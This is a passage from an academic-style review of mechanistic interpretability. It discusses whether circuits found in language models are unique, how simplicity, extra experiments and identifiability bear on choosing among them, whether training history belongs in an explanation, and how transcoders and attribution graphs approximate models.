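How much the circuits overlap also depends on how much they have to explain. When Edge Pruning only had to find circuits that predict the right name, the least similar pair shared 6% of their combined edges. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, the least similar pair shared 34%. Requiring a circuit to explain more therefore leaves less room for alternatives, though in this case more than one circuit still passed.

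### Alternative groups of neurons

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested small groups of neurons in three language models with one to two billion parameters, using questions that take two steps to answer. For example, to say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to work out that the character is Simba and then that the killer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all.

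The experiment covered 32 cases, each pairing one question with one of the three models. Replacing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. The full group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer.

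Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident in its answer. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original logit difference between the final and intermediate answers was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 cases where it was 4 or more. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing the results for one of the models, so the pattern still needs to be confirmed on new questions.

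Simple arithmetic could explain much of this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the logit difference by 0.5. If the difference starts at 2, any five neurons are enough to reverse the preference, and the 12 contain two separate sets of five. If it starts at 4, reversing the preference takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects were roughly additive, as this example assumes. Whether a set looks unique therefore depends on how strongly the model prefers its answer as well as on how the network is organised.

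These sets are also not circuits in the usual sense, because Yavuz did not test whether they could produce an answer on their own. Part of their effect came from disrupting the model in general. When Yavuz instead inserted activations from an unrelated two-step question, the logit difference still typically fell by 85% to 92%.

### Whether different circuits compute different things

Two circuits that share few edges might still carry out the same computation. Two 2026 studies reach different conclusions about this. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that structurally different circuits do the same thing, while Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, concludes that circuits for one task are not interchangeable.

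| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying a token from earlier in the text | The Mary and John task |
| What varied | How common the input tokens are | Seven choices of analysis |
| Circuits | 75 | 7,561 results, 3,218 of them distinct |
| Share of combined edges in common | 37% to 79% on average | 4% for the median pair |
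| Main result | 81% to 97% of the benefit of extra edges transfers to other inputs | Circuits are right on largely unrelated sets of sentences |

In the copying task, a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to output "D". The researchers used ACDC to find circuits for tokens in four frequency bands and for a mixture of them. They started with the edges found under all five conditions, then added the edges found under only one, such as rare tokens. In the largest model, these added edges raised accuracy by an average of 0.756 on the tokens for which ACDC had selected them and by 0.733 on the others. Edges that looked specific to one kind of token therefore also helped with the others.

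To check that this method can detect different mechanisms, the researchers also trained small transformers to copy from the text after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In these models, edges found for one rule gave no benefit on the other.

Another test replaced the model's internal state on one kind of token, rare or common, with its state on the other. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time. But this figure comes from late layers, where the state may already contain the answer. It shows that the model represents answers for rare and common tokens in the same format, but it is weaker evidence that the model computes them by the same steps.

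Mahale varied the analysis instead of the inputs, using different published options for choices such as the search objective, baseline, prompts and score. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers. The EU's AI Act motivated the study because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and two competent analysts should be able to file compatible accounts.

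The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of analyses. The most common statement (41.1%) placed a widely distributed circuit in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) placed a sparse circuit in the late layers. Fixing the score reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. Some of this disagreement is less serious because a small circuit might contain only the last steps of a mechanism, while a larger one includes the earlier steps too. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Random circuits disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the searches found some information about location.

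To test whether the circuits do the same thing, Mahale recorded which sentences each one got right. Two circuits gave the same verdict, right or wrong, 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement we would expect by chance:

κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015.

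Many of these circuits, however, are poor candidates for an explanation. About a third had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits, which were right 51% of the time, passed one of the study's selection rules but would fail an ordinary sufficiency test. We should not expect two circuits with near-chance accuracy to be right on the same sentences. A stronger finding is that kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the larger circuits, including those that were right about 95% of the time.

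The same correction weakens one piece of evidence on the other side. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, and the circuits' average accuracy ranged from 88% to 96% across models. Two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79% of examples if each were 88% accurate, and on about 92% if each were 96% accurate, so the observed agreement is roughly what unrelated errors would produce.

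The transfer test measures whether circuits can succeed on each other's inputs, while kappa mostly reflects where accurate circuits fail. Both results could be right, because two circuits could use the same steps when they succeed but fail on different sentences if their searches dropped different supporting edges. Neither result shows whether any two circuits follow the same algorithm. Testing that would require intervening on the circuits' intermediate steps.

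### Choosing the simplest circuit

Scientists often use simplicity and other explanatory virtues to choose between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi developed such criteria for mechanistic interpretability in 2025. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of the field, partly accepts their approach but points out that these virtues do not always identify a single best explanation.

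A preference for small circuits removes some candidates, such as those that only add idle components to another circuit, but it is less convincing when the candidates have little in common. Méloux and colleagues question whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it uses one more node. The three-edge circuit in GPT-2 small is also far simpler than Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit, but it probably describes the intact model less well.

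Simplicity also cannot decide between symmetric circuits. In the OR network, A and B both copy X, and swapping them does not change the result of any experiment. Any measure of simplicity that depends only on how many components a circuit has and how they are connected therefore gives {A} and {B} the same score.

We get the same result if we treat simplicity as a prior probability, which we then update on the evidence:

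P({A} | data) / P({B} | data) = [P(data | {A}) / P(data | {B})] × [P({A}) / P({B})]

The first ratio on the right is 1 because the two circuits fit the data equally well, and the second is 1 because they are equally simple. More data of the same kind leaves the odds at 1 to 1. Breaking the tie with a rule such as "prefer the component with the lower number" would be arbitrary, because the numbering has nothing to do with which component produces the behavior. Choosing only one would also be a mistake, since the network uses both.

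### Adding experiments that separate the candidates

Another response is to run experiments for which the candidate circuits predict different results. In the OR network, we can ablate one component at a time by setting it to 0, then compare the network's score with the score each circuit predicts.

| Experiment | Network's score | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
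| Ablate nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first experiment cannot distinguish between the candidates. The other two experiments reject {A} and {B}, leaving only {A, B}. They resolve the tie between {A} and {B} by showing that both are incomplete, which a preference for small circuits would not have revealed.

It is hard to know which experiments to run. Even these ablations would not distinguish a duplicate from an idle backup, and some pathways may be redundant only on certain inputs.

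Running more experiments is also not enough if the range of permitted explanations is too wide. Sutter and colleagues showed that almost any algorithm fits a network if researchers may use any reversible recoding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends more varied interventions when the ambiguity comes from redundant pathways in the network, and limits on which explanations researchers will accept when it comes from explanations that are too flexible.

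### Reporting every circuit that passes

If a tie remains, researchers can report all the tied explanations instead of picking one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as something to estimate from data, like a quantity in statistics, and asks researchers to specify three things:

- the queries, which are the questions the explanation should answer, such as what the model outputs after a given ablation, and how much weight each one gets (μ);
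- the admissible explanations, such as all circuits made of attention heads (E);
- a discrepancy measure for how far an explanation's answer is from the network's (D).

The error of an explanation e is then its average discrepancy over the queries:

L(e) = average over queries q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The task is identifiable if one admissible explanation has a lower error than all the others, treating explanations with only harmless differences as the same. Otherwise, the result is the set of all explanations that tie for the lowest error. In the OR network, if we query only the intact network's output, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all tie. If we also query the output under each of the two single ablations, only {A, B} remains.

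In this framework, considering fewer candidate explanations can make one look unique, so a researcher who tests only one algorithm is bound to find a unique winner. If some explanation answers every query perfectly, dropping queries can never reduce the number of perfect explanations. The paper recommends that researchers report any restriction on the candidates as an assumption.

For a language model, researchers can only sample the set of passing circuits, for example by varying the random seed or the order of removal, and must then summarise the sample. Keeping only what all the circuits share can discard too much. In the OR network, {A} and {B} share nothing, even though the network needs at least one of them. This may have happened in the largest model in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while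 the edges that appeared in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it. But a majority rule would also fail if the circuits were split evenly among several alternatives. A better summary of the OR network is "A or B", because it shows that either is enough.

The position paper also recommends checking whether a method finds explanations where none exist. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. The equivalent check for a neural network is to apply the same method to B copies with random weights. If r of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

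p = (1 + r) / (B + 1).

One such experiment used simple classifiers to predict, from the activations of the language model BERT, whether film reviews were positive or negative. The classifiers did better than chance at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. This check can show that a method would find an explanation in almost any network, but it cannot help choose between two circuits that both do well in a trained network.

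### What realists and pragmatists conclude

A realist about explanation thinks that a network implements a particular algorithm and that a good explanation describes it. One small network has 85 perfect circuits, so passing the test is weak evidence of having found the right one, though this does not refute realism. A realist needs identifiability before claiming to have found the actual mechanism rather than a candidate. In the OR network, the realist can say that the mechanism includes both A and B and that {A} and {B} each describe half of it. Strevens's account is more permissive, since it can count each half as a complete explanation, as it does with the two cannonballs.

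Realism is harder to defend if no experiment could distinguish the remaining candidates. Méloux and colleagues compare this possibility to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make identical predictions but describe different underlying entities. Researchers can already read every parameter and activation in a neural network, so any disagreement that no experiment could settle would be about which higher-level description is true.

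A pragmatist judges explanations by what they let people predict and control, so several can be acceptable at once. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute over a method for locating an algorithm's variables in a network. Critics objected that the method's interventions could activate normally dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation might misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied that the explanation still let people predict and control the model's behaviour. Both sides could be right, because they wanted different things from the explanation.

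A pragmatist can still reject a circuit that passes a test. Suppose an engineer wants to stop the OR network from copying X and relies on the circuit {A}, which reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. She disables A, but the network still copies X through B. {A} is a bad explanation for her purpose, and she could have found this out with the same single-component ablations a realist would use to show that {A} is incomplete.

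## Whether training history belongs in the explanation

The engineer who disabled A and found that the network still copied X through B may want to know how the network produces its output, and also why training left it with two components that do the same job. A circuit describes the finished network, so it can answer only the first question.

Siegel and Craver illustrate the difference with the kidney, which regulates the concentration of blood plasma. A constitutive explanation describes how the kidney's parts work together to do this now. An etiological explanation describes how the kidney develops, or how natural selection shaped it. Siegel and Craver accept both kinds and judge each by its own standards. For a neural network, an etiological explanation would cite the training data, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and the random seed, which sets the parameters' starting values.

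### The argument from fixed weights

One argument for leaving history out runs as follows ("weights" is another name for parameters):

1. A network's weights, architecture and input together determine its output.
2. So if the weights stay the same, a different training history would not change the output.
3. A factor that would not change the output is irrelevant to explaining it.
4. So training history is irrelevant to explaining the output.

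Step 1 is true of the logits, apart from small rounding differences between computers. A chatbot may also use random numbers to choose among likely words, but those numbers don't depend on its training. Step 2 then follows. If someone copied GPT-2 small's weights into a blank network, the copy would output "Mary" by the same computation without ever having been trained.

Step 3 is the weak point. Different training would probably have produced different weights, and might have produced a different output. Training history therefore affects the output through the weights, and holding the weights fixed hides that effect. The same reasoning would make the whole circuit irrelevant, because the vector at the final position after the last layer determines the logits. If we hold that vector fixed, no change to any of the 26 heads affects the output.

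A better reason to leave training history out of a circuit explanation is that it is conditionally irrelevant, meaning that it makes no further difference once the circuit is fully described. Researchers usually compare two runs of one network. The heads' activations differ between the runs, but the training history is the same, so it cannot account for the difference. The weights are also the same in both runs, but a full description of the circuit already covers them because they determine how each head turns its input into its output.

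This reason does not apply when we ask why the network has one mechanism rather than another, because we can't hold the weights fixed when they are what we want to explain. Saying that the network has two copying components because its weights contain two only restates the fact.

Some descriptions of components combine the two questions. Calling component B a backup for component A may mean only that B would take over if A stopped working, which is a fact about the present weights. The claim that training produced B because B protected the network against losing A is about history and needs separate evidence.

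### The case for studying training

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI has to explain how models develop. They accept that explaining why a model gave a certain output is useful, but consider it limited because the explanation covers only one set of weights. An account of training could apply to every model that the same process produces. It should eventually let researchers predict a model's properties, intervene during training, and design training to produce the properties they want.

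This is a good argument for asking the etiological question, but it does not show that a circuit explanation is incomplete without an answer. A physiologist can explain how the kidney works without describing how it develops in the embryo. Biderman and colleagues also claim that we can trust the link between a mechanism and a behaviour more if it holds throughout training and in different settings. This claim is about evidence, and it bears more directly on circuits.

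Their main success is the induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token that followed it. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form abruptly early in training, just as models get better at using earlier text in the prompt (in-context learning). Later studies complicated this link, finding that in-context learning can fade as training continues and that models rely less on induction heads for tasks they have memorised.

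In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) tested whether particular training texts are responsible for these heads. They estimated how each text affected a head's function, counting only changes to that head's own parameters. They then retrained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, over the period in which the heads emerge. They ignored the most influential texts in some runs and repeated them in others. These texts made up at most 10% of the total in each case.

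The most influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless characters. Ignoring these texts delayed the heads' formation and repeating them sped it up, while doing the same to random texts had little effect. But the heads reached similar final scores in all conditions, and their scores still rose when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the texts. The repetitive texts therefore help to explain when the heads formed, but not why they formed. Chen, Luo and Pan attribute the heads' eventual formation to the training data as a whole.

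In-context learning improved or worsened along with the heads, and the paper overstates this result by presenting it as direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. Woodward's conditions require an intervention on the heads to affect in-context learning only through the heads, but repetitive text could also have improved it through other components.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) provides a more selective test. It uses 19 quantities to describe the training of a small model. Three of them grow large and together form an induction head. When the researchers let only these three change during training, the head still formed, slightly faster than when all 19 could change. This shows that the other 16 are unnecessary for the head's development, just as an ablation can show that a component is unnecessary for an output.

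### Neurons left over from early training

Biderman and colleagues' other main example concerns neurons in image classifiers that respond mostly to one class, such as one breed of dog. Such neurons look easy to interpret, but researchers had found that they could often remove them from the earlier layers with little loss of accuracy. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why networks learn them at all. They trained a standard classifier, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet photographs for 90 epochs, or passes through the data, and measured each neuron's selectivity:

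SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation for all other classes. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) A neuron with μ_max = 3 and μ_rest = 1 scores 0.5.

Average selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers. In ten networks, Ranadive and colleagues ablated neurons in order of selectivity at different points in training. In the early and middle layers, this did more damage in the first epochs than later, although the trend was less clear in one of the three groups of layers.

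They also trained networks with a penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers, five under each condition. Networks given a strong penalty from the start ended up clearly less accurate, but those given the same penalty from epoch 5 did almost as well as networks with no penalty. Delaying the penalty by just one epoch was enough to avoid the harm. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in these layers of a trained network are left over from a period when the network needed them.

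The timing supports this, but ablating neurons in random order did more damage than ablating the most selective ones at every epoch, so the selective neurons were never especially important. A strong penalty at the very start may also disrupt learning in ways unrelated to selectivity. Networks slowly recovered if the penalty stopped after the first few epochs, so early selectivity helps training but is not essential.

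A circuit for the finished classifier could properly omit many of these neurons, because ablation shows that they make little difference to its answers. If the conclusion is right, the training record suggests why the classifier has them anyway, which the circuit would not explain.

### Whether the algorithm outlasts its heads

Researchers usually study a circuit in one finished model, so it is unclear whether its details would persist with more training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits for four tasks, including the Mary and John task, over 300 billion tokens of training. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each saved checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

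Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia 160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" stopped doing so just as another head took over. The model's performance stayed roughly stable throughout.

Tigges and colleagues worked out the Mary and John circuit in the final model to check whether the algorithm had changed too. The circuit had three steps, much like the one in GPT-2 small. The induction and duplicate token heads pass information to the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers. The name movers then act on the output alongside copy suppression heads, which lower the wrong name's logit.

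For each step, they measured the effect of ablating these heads on the logit difference, as a share of the effect of ablating all the heads that could play the same role. Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly stable, with no dramatic shifts when individual heads changed roles. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step.

This is good evidence that the algorithm persisted, but the measures test only for steps that the researchers had found in the final model. With a share of 50%, the model may also use other routes, and these could have changed without the researchers noticing. Search noise is less of a concern. Repeated searches of an unchanged model can return different circuits, but Tigges and colleagues also scored what each head does, and those scores changed for the heads that swapped roles.

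Across model sizes, name movers emerged after a similar amount of training, between 2 and 8 billion tokens. The larger models' circuits for the Mary and John task had the same general structure as Pythia 160M's, except that they also included duplicate token heads. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation between model size and number of nodes of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

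The match with GPT-2 small is weaker. In Pythia, the copy suppression heads help by lowering the wrong name's logit, whereas the corresponding heads in GPT-2 small, the negative name movers, lower the correct name's logit. Heads with the same general function can therefore improve performance in one model and reduce it in another. The Pythia models also all share the same design and training data. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

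There is less evidence about random seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads that attend to the previous token emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in every seed of Pythia 14M. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which the heads most responsible for choosing between a word's meanings were in different layers in different seeds. They also cite cases in which both the algorithm and the model's behaviour on unusual inputs varied.

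They conclude that a claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes how one network happened to turn out, and that a theory should describe what stays the same across seeds. This is right if we want to explain why models of a certain kind can do a task. But someone who wants to edit one model needs to know which heads it uses, even if a model trained from another seed would have used different ones.

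### Explanations of redundancy by training

Training might also explain why networks contain duplicates and backups. A popular suggestion is that the backup heads in GPT-2 small result from dropout, a technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. Dropout would favor networks that develop substitutes for the missing components.

The idea is plausible but untested for these heads. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) comes close to testing it with a toy transformer that learned to copy a number. During training, the researchers dropped each attention layer's output with probability 0.4, always keeping at least one layer, and the trained model contained many redundant parts. But dropping whole layers is much harsher than ordinary dropout. A direct test would count the backup heads in two language models whose training differed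 only in dropout.

Redundancy could also result from the order in which heads form. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied a small transformer with several redundant induction heads. One of them formed first and got 98% of the training sequences right with the other heads in its layer turned off. The paper suggests that later heads form to correct the remaining mistakes. A later head would then overlap with the first on most inputs without having developed as a substitute for it. One test supported this hypothesis, and another was inconclusive because it covered only one head.

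*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) starts from the training data and argues that models develop separate circuits for separate kinds of evidence about the next token. It also assumes that each extra piece of evidence adds less to the output. Suppose either of two circuits alone raises the right token's score from 0 to 3, and both together raise it to 4. Removing one then lowers the score by only 1. The remaining circuit seems to compensate for the loss even though its own activity has not changed. This explanation depends on the assumption of diminishing returns, which researchers would have to check in each model.

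Another suggestion is that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce error, naturally spreads each function over many components. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) makes this claim about a language model in which ablating a single unit hardly changed the predictions. One such unit distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words. Removing that distinction from the layer's whole output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. The experiment shows that many units carry the information, but it doesn't show that gradient descent caused this.

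Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, varied the training procedure itself, and their results count against a general tendency to spread. They trained a small network to add numbers modulo 31, so that 20 + 15 gives 4. To measure how widely the network spread this computation over the n = 256 neurons in its first hidden layer, they used the size aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights:

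effective number of neurons = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

If two neurons have outgoing weights of size 1 and the other 254 have weights of 0, the effective number is 2²/2, or 2. If all 256 neurons have weights of the same nonzero size, it is 256.

With standard training, the effective number was about 154, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused. Sager and colleagues changed the procedure so that every neuron in the layer received an equally strong learning signal, while keeping the data, starting weights and other settings the same. The effective number rose to 254. The network still represented numbers as angles on a circle and added the angles. Its accuracy on new sums fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%.

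Under the standard procedure, the computation was spread almost evenly over the layer when the network had just memorised its training examples, and became concentrated as the network learned to handle new sums. The procedure uses weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight towards zero. When a neuron's learning signal is weak, it cannot offset this shrinkage.

The spread-out networks lost less performance when the researchers deleted random neurons, which is evidence of redundancy. The spread alone would not show this, because a network might need all 254 neurons it uses. The training procedure therefore changed the network's tolerance to damage but not its algorithm. This is unusually direct evidence for an etiological explanation, because the compared networks differed only in the part of their training history being tested. The main experiments used small networks and simple tasks,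 so they do not settle why language models have backup heads.

### Explaining a network by its recipe

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest that the training recipe may be the best explanation we can get. In fewer than 100 lines of code, a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training it has millions of weights, and nobody can summarise what they do. Lillicrap and Kording think we understand the network best through its architecture, its learning rule and the objective that training optimises, along with the data, which we can point to but not summarise.

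Their argument depends on compression. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. Most of the information in a capable network comes from a complicated world, so they expect any short description of its computation to perform badly. The training recipe is short because it leaves the world's details to the data. It is also useful because engineers can change it to build networks for other tasks.

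But the training recipe does not explain how a network produces a given output. It is the same for sentences that GPT-2 small gets right and those it gets wrong, so it cannot explain why the model outputs "Mary" on one and the wrong name on another. Following the recipe would reproduce the behaviour, but only in another network that we would not understand. Lillicrap and Kording themselves say that we cannot state how a trained network tells a cat from a dog, and they leave open the possibility that researchers may one day find a compact description.

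Lillicrap and Kording's argument is also about everything a network can do, while a circuit explanation covers one contrast on a limited set of inputs. A network may have no short description as a whole, but its choice between two names may still take only a few steps that researchers can describe. The modular addition network does have a short description of everything it does, though they could reply that its task is simple. Whether a compact explanation exists therefore depends on the behaviour, and researchers can find out only by looking for one.

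### What training adds to a test of a finished circuit

Training history can provide evidence about a circuit even when it isn't part of the explanation. The simplest such evidence is timing. Tigges and colleagues found that name movers emerge during or just before the time when a model learns the Mary and John task, as we would expect if the model needs them. A head that formed long afterwards could not explain how the model first managed the task. But many components form in the same period, so a match in timing is only a correlation and doesn't show that the model uses a particular head for the task.

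Changing when a component develops gives stronger evidence of its role in training. Biderman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered when a language model developed internal representations of syntax, and found that this affected the model's later breakthrough in grammar. The experiment tests whether the representations helped the ability develop, whereas ablating them in the finished model shows only whether the model uses them now. As with the repetitive texts, the change to training must not affect the ability by another route.

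Checkpoints can also help identify duplicates. Suppose that A forms before B in the OR network. At a checkpoint after A forms but before B does, ablating A to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, although the same ablation has no effect in the finished network. So the researcher doesn't have to find and remove B to learn that A can do the job. She would still have to test A in the finished network, because a head can lose its role later in training, as the name mover in Pythia 160M did.

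## Whether the criteria carry over to sparse circuits in large networks

Most of the circuits described so far consist of attention heads and MLP blocks in small models. Heads and blocks usually do several unrelated things, so a circuit built from them can pass every test and still be hard to interpret. Researchers who study larger models therefore often look for sparse circuits, which use a small number of simpler components. One way to find such a circuit is to build a second, more readable network and search there instead. Using that circuit to explain the original network relies on the following inference:

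1. The circuit is sufficient for the behaviour in the sparse model.
2. The sparse model matches the original on the inputs in question.
3. The match survives interventions, so that the same change has the same effect in both.
4. So the circuit explains the behaviour of the original.

Premises 1 and 2 are not enough without premise 3, because two networks can produce the same outputs through different steps, as Networks 1 and 2 did in the task about matching pairs. Premise 3 can be partly true, since a match can hold under some interventions and not others. Even if all three premises hold, the circuit may explain only part of the behaviour, because a sufficient circuit can omit a duplicate pathway.

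### Transcoders and replacement models

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP, trained to approximate the MLP's output from the same input. Its units, called features, far outnumber the MLP's, but only a few are active on any token. Training penalises both the transcoder's error and the activity of its features.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoders had up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the research model's largest transcoder, an average of 88 features were active on each token.

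A replacement model substitutes the features for every MLP and keeps the original attention heads. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still cites about 50%.

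Agreement also depends on the inputs. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original on 98.7% of tokens in the task studied. The paper concludes that poor transcoders cannot explain why one kind of circuit was missing from that model. This conclusion is too strong, because a transcoder can reproduce a network's outputs using the wrong components.

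*Sparse Transformer* (2026) measured this problem in a transformer whose true components the researchers knew. The transcoder's normalised squared error was only 0.01, but its features' output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

Matching the original model's internal activations does not guarantee that the sparse parts will work inside that model either. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) added sparse features to a base model to make it imitate a reasoning model. When the researchers left the bridging loss out of the training objective, the imitation's activations stayed close to the reasoning model's. But swapping the imitation into some of the reasoning model's layers changed that model's predictions much more than when the loss was included.

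### Exact agreement by construction

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which makes two changes to the replacement model. It freezes the attention patterns (the weights that determine where each head attends) and the normalisation (a rescaling of the vectors between layers) at the values they had in the original run. It also adds an error node for each MLP output, which supplies whatever the features failed to reconstruct:

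error = original MLP output − reconstructed output

For example, if the MLP contributes 5 and the features reconstruct 4, the error node supplies 1, so the local replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt. If the transcoder's features never fired, the error node would supply 5 and the match would still be exact. Exact agreement on the chosen prompt is therefore no evidence that the features are sufficient for the behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues say that it also does not guarantee that the two models share a mechanism.

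The analysis produces an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The weight of an edge from a feature is the feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the next node. Because attention and normalisation are frozen, the total input to a feature is the sum of the weights of its incoming edges. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because the graph does not explain where their values come from.

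One of their graphs shows why the 18-layer model continues "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports, including both basketball and football. Another runs from "Michael Jordan" to basketball features, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". The second path is the important one for explaining why the model outputs "basketball" rather than "football", but the first also matters for explaining why it outputs "basketball" rather than a word that isn't a sport. The graph includes both paths because it traces everything that affects the output, so the researcher still has to choose which alternative output to compare with "basketball".

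### How much of a graph the features account for

Since the match is exact however bad the features are, Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The influence of a path is then the product of its edges. This gives two scores:

- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens along paths without error nodes.
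- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over the nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.

This "completeness" measures how much of the graph's input comes from features and tokens, and does not involve knocking out parts of a circuit.

Suppose the output takes 0.8 of its input from a feature f and 0.2 from an error node, and f takes 0.75 of its input from tokens and 0.25 from another error node. The only path without an error node runs from the tokens through f to the output, so the replacement score is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and f has a weight of 0.8, which gives

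(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.78.

The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If every node takes 0.8 of its input from the node before it, a path of two edges keeps 0.64 of the influence and a path of four keeps 0.41, while the completeness score is 0.8 in both cases.

The table shows some published scores. The first two rows come from a single example graph, not an average. The other two come from *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which compares ways of choosing which features are active.

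| Transcoder | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The per-layer transcoder, whose features contribute only to their own layer, has nearly the same completeness score as the cross-layer one but a much lower replacement score. Longer paths would explain the lower replacement score. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 edges with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one.

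Shorter paths are not necessarily more accurate, however. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapses into layer 1. The per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph misrepresents its mechanism. Skipping steps that the original model takes can therefore raise a transcoder's replacement score.

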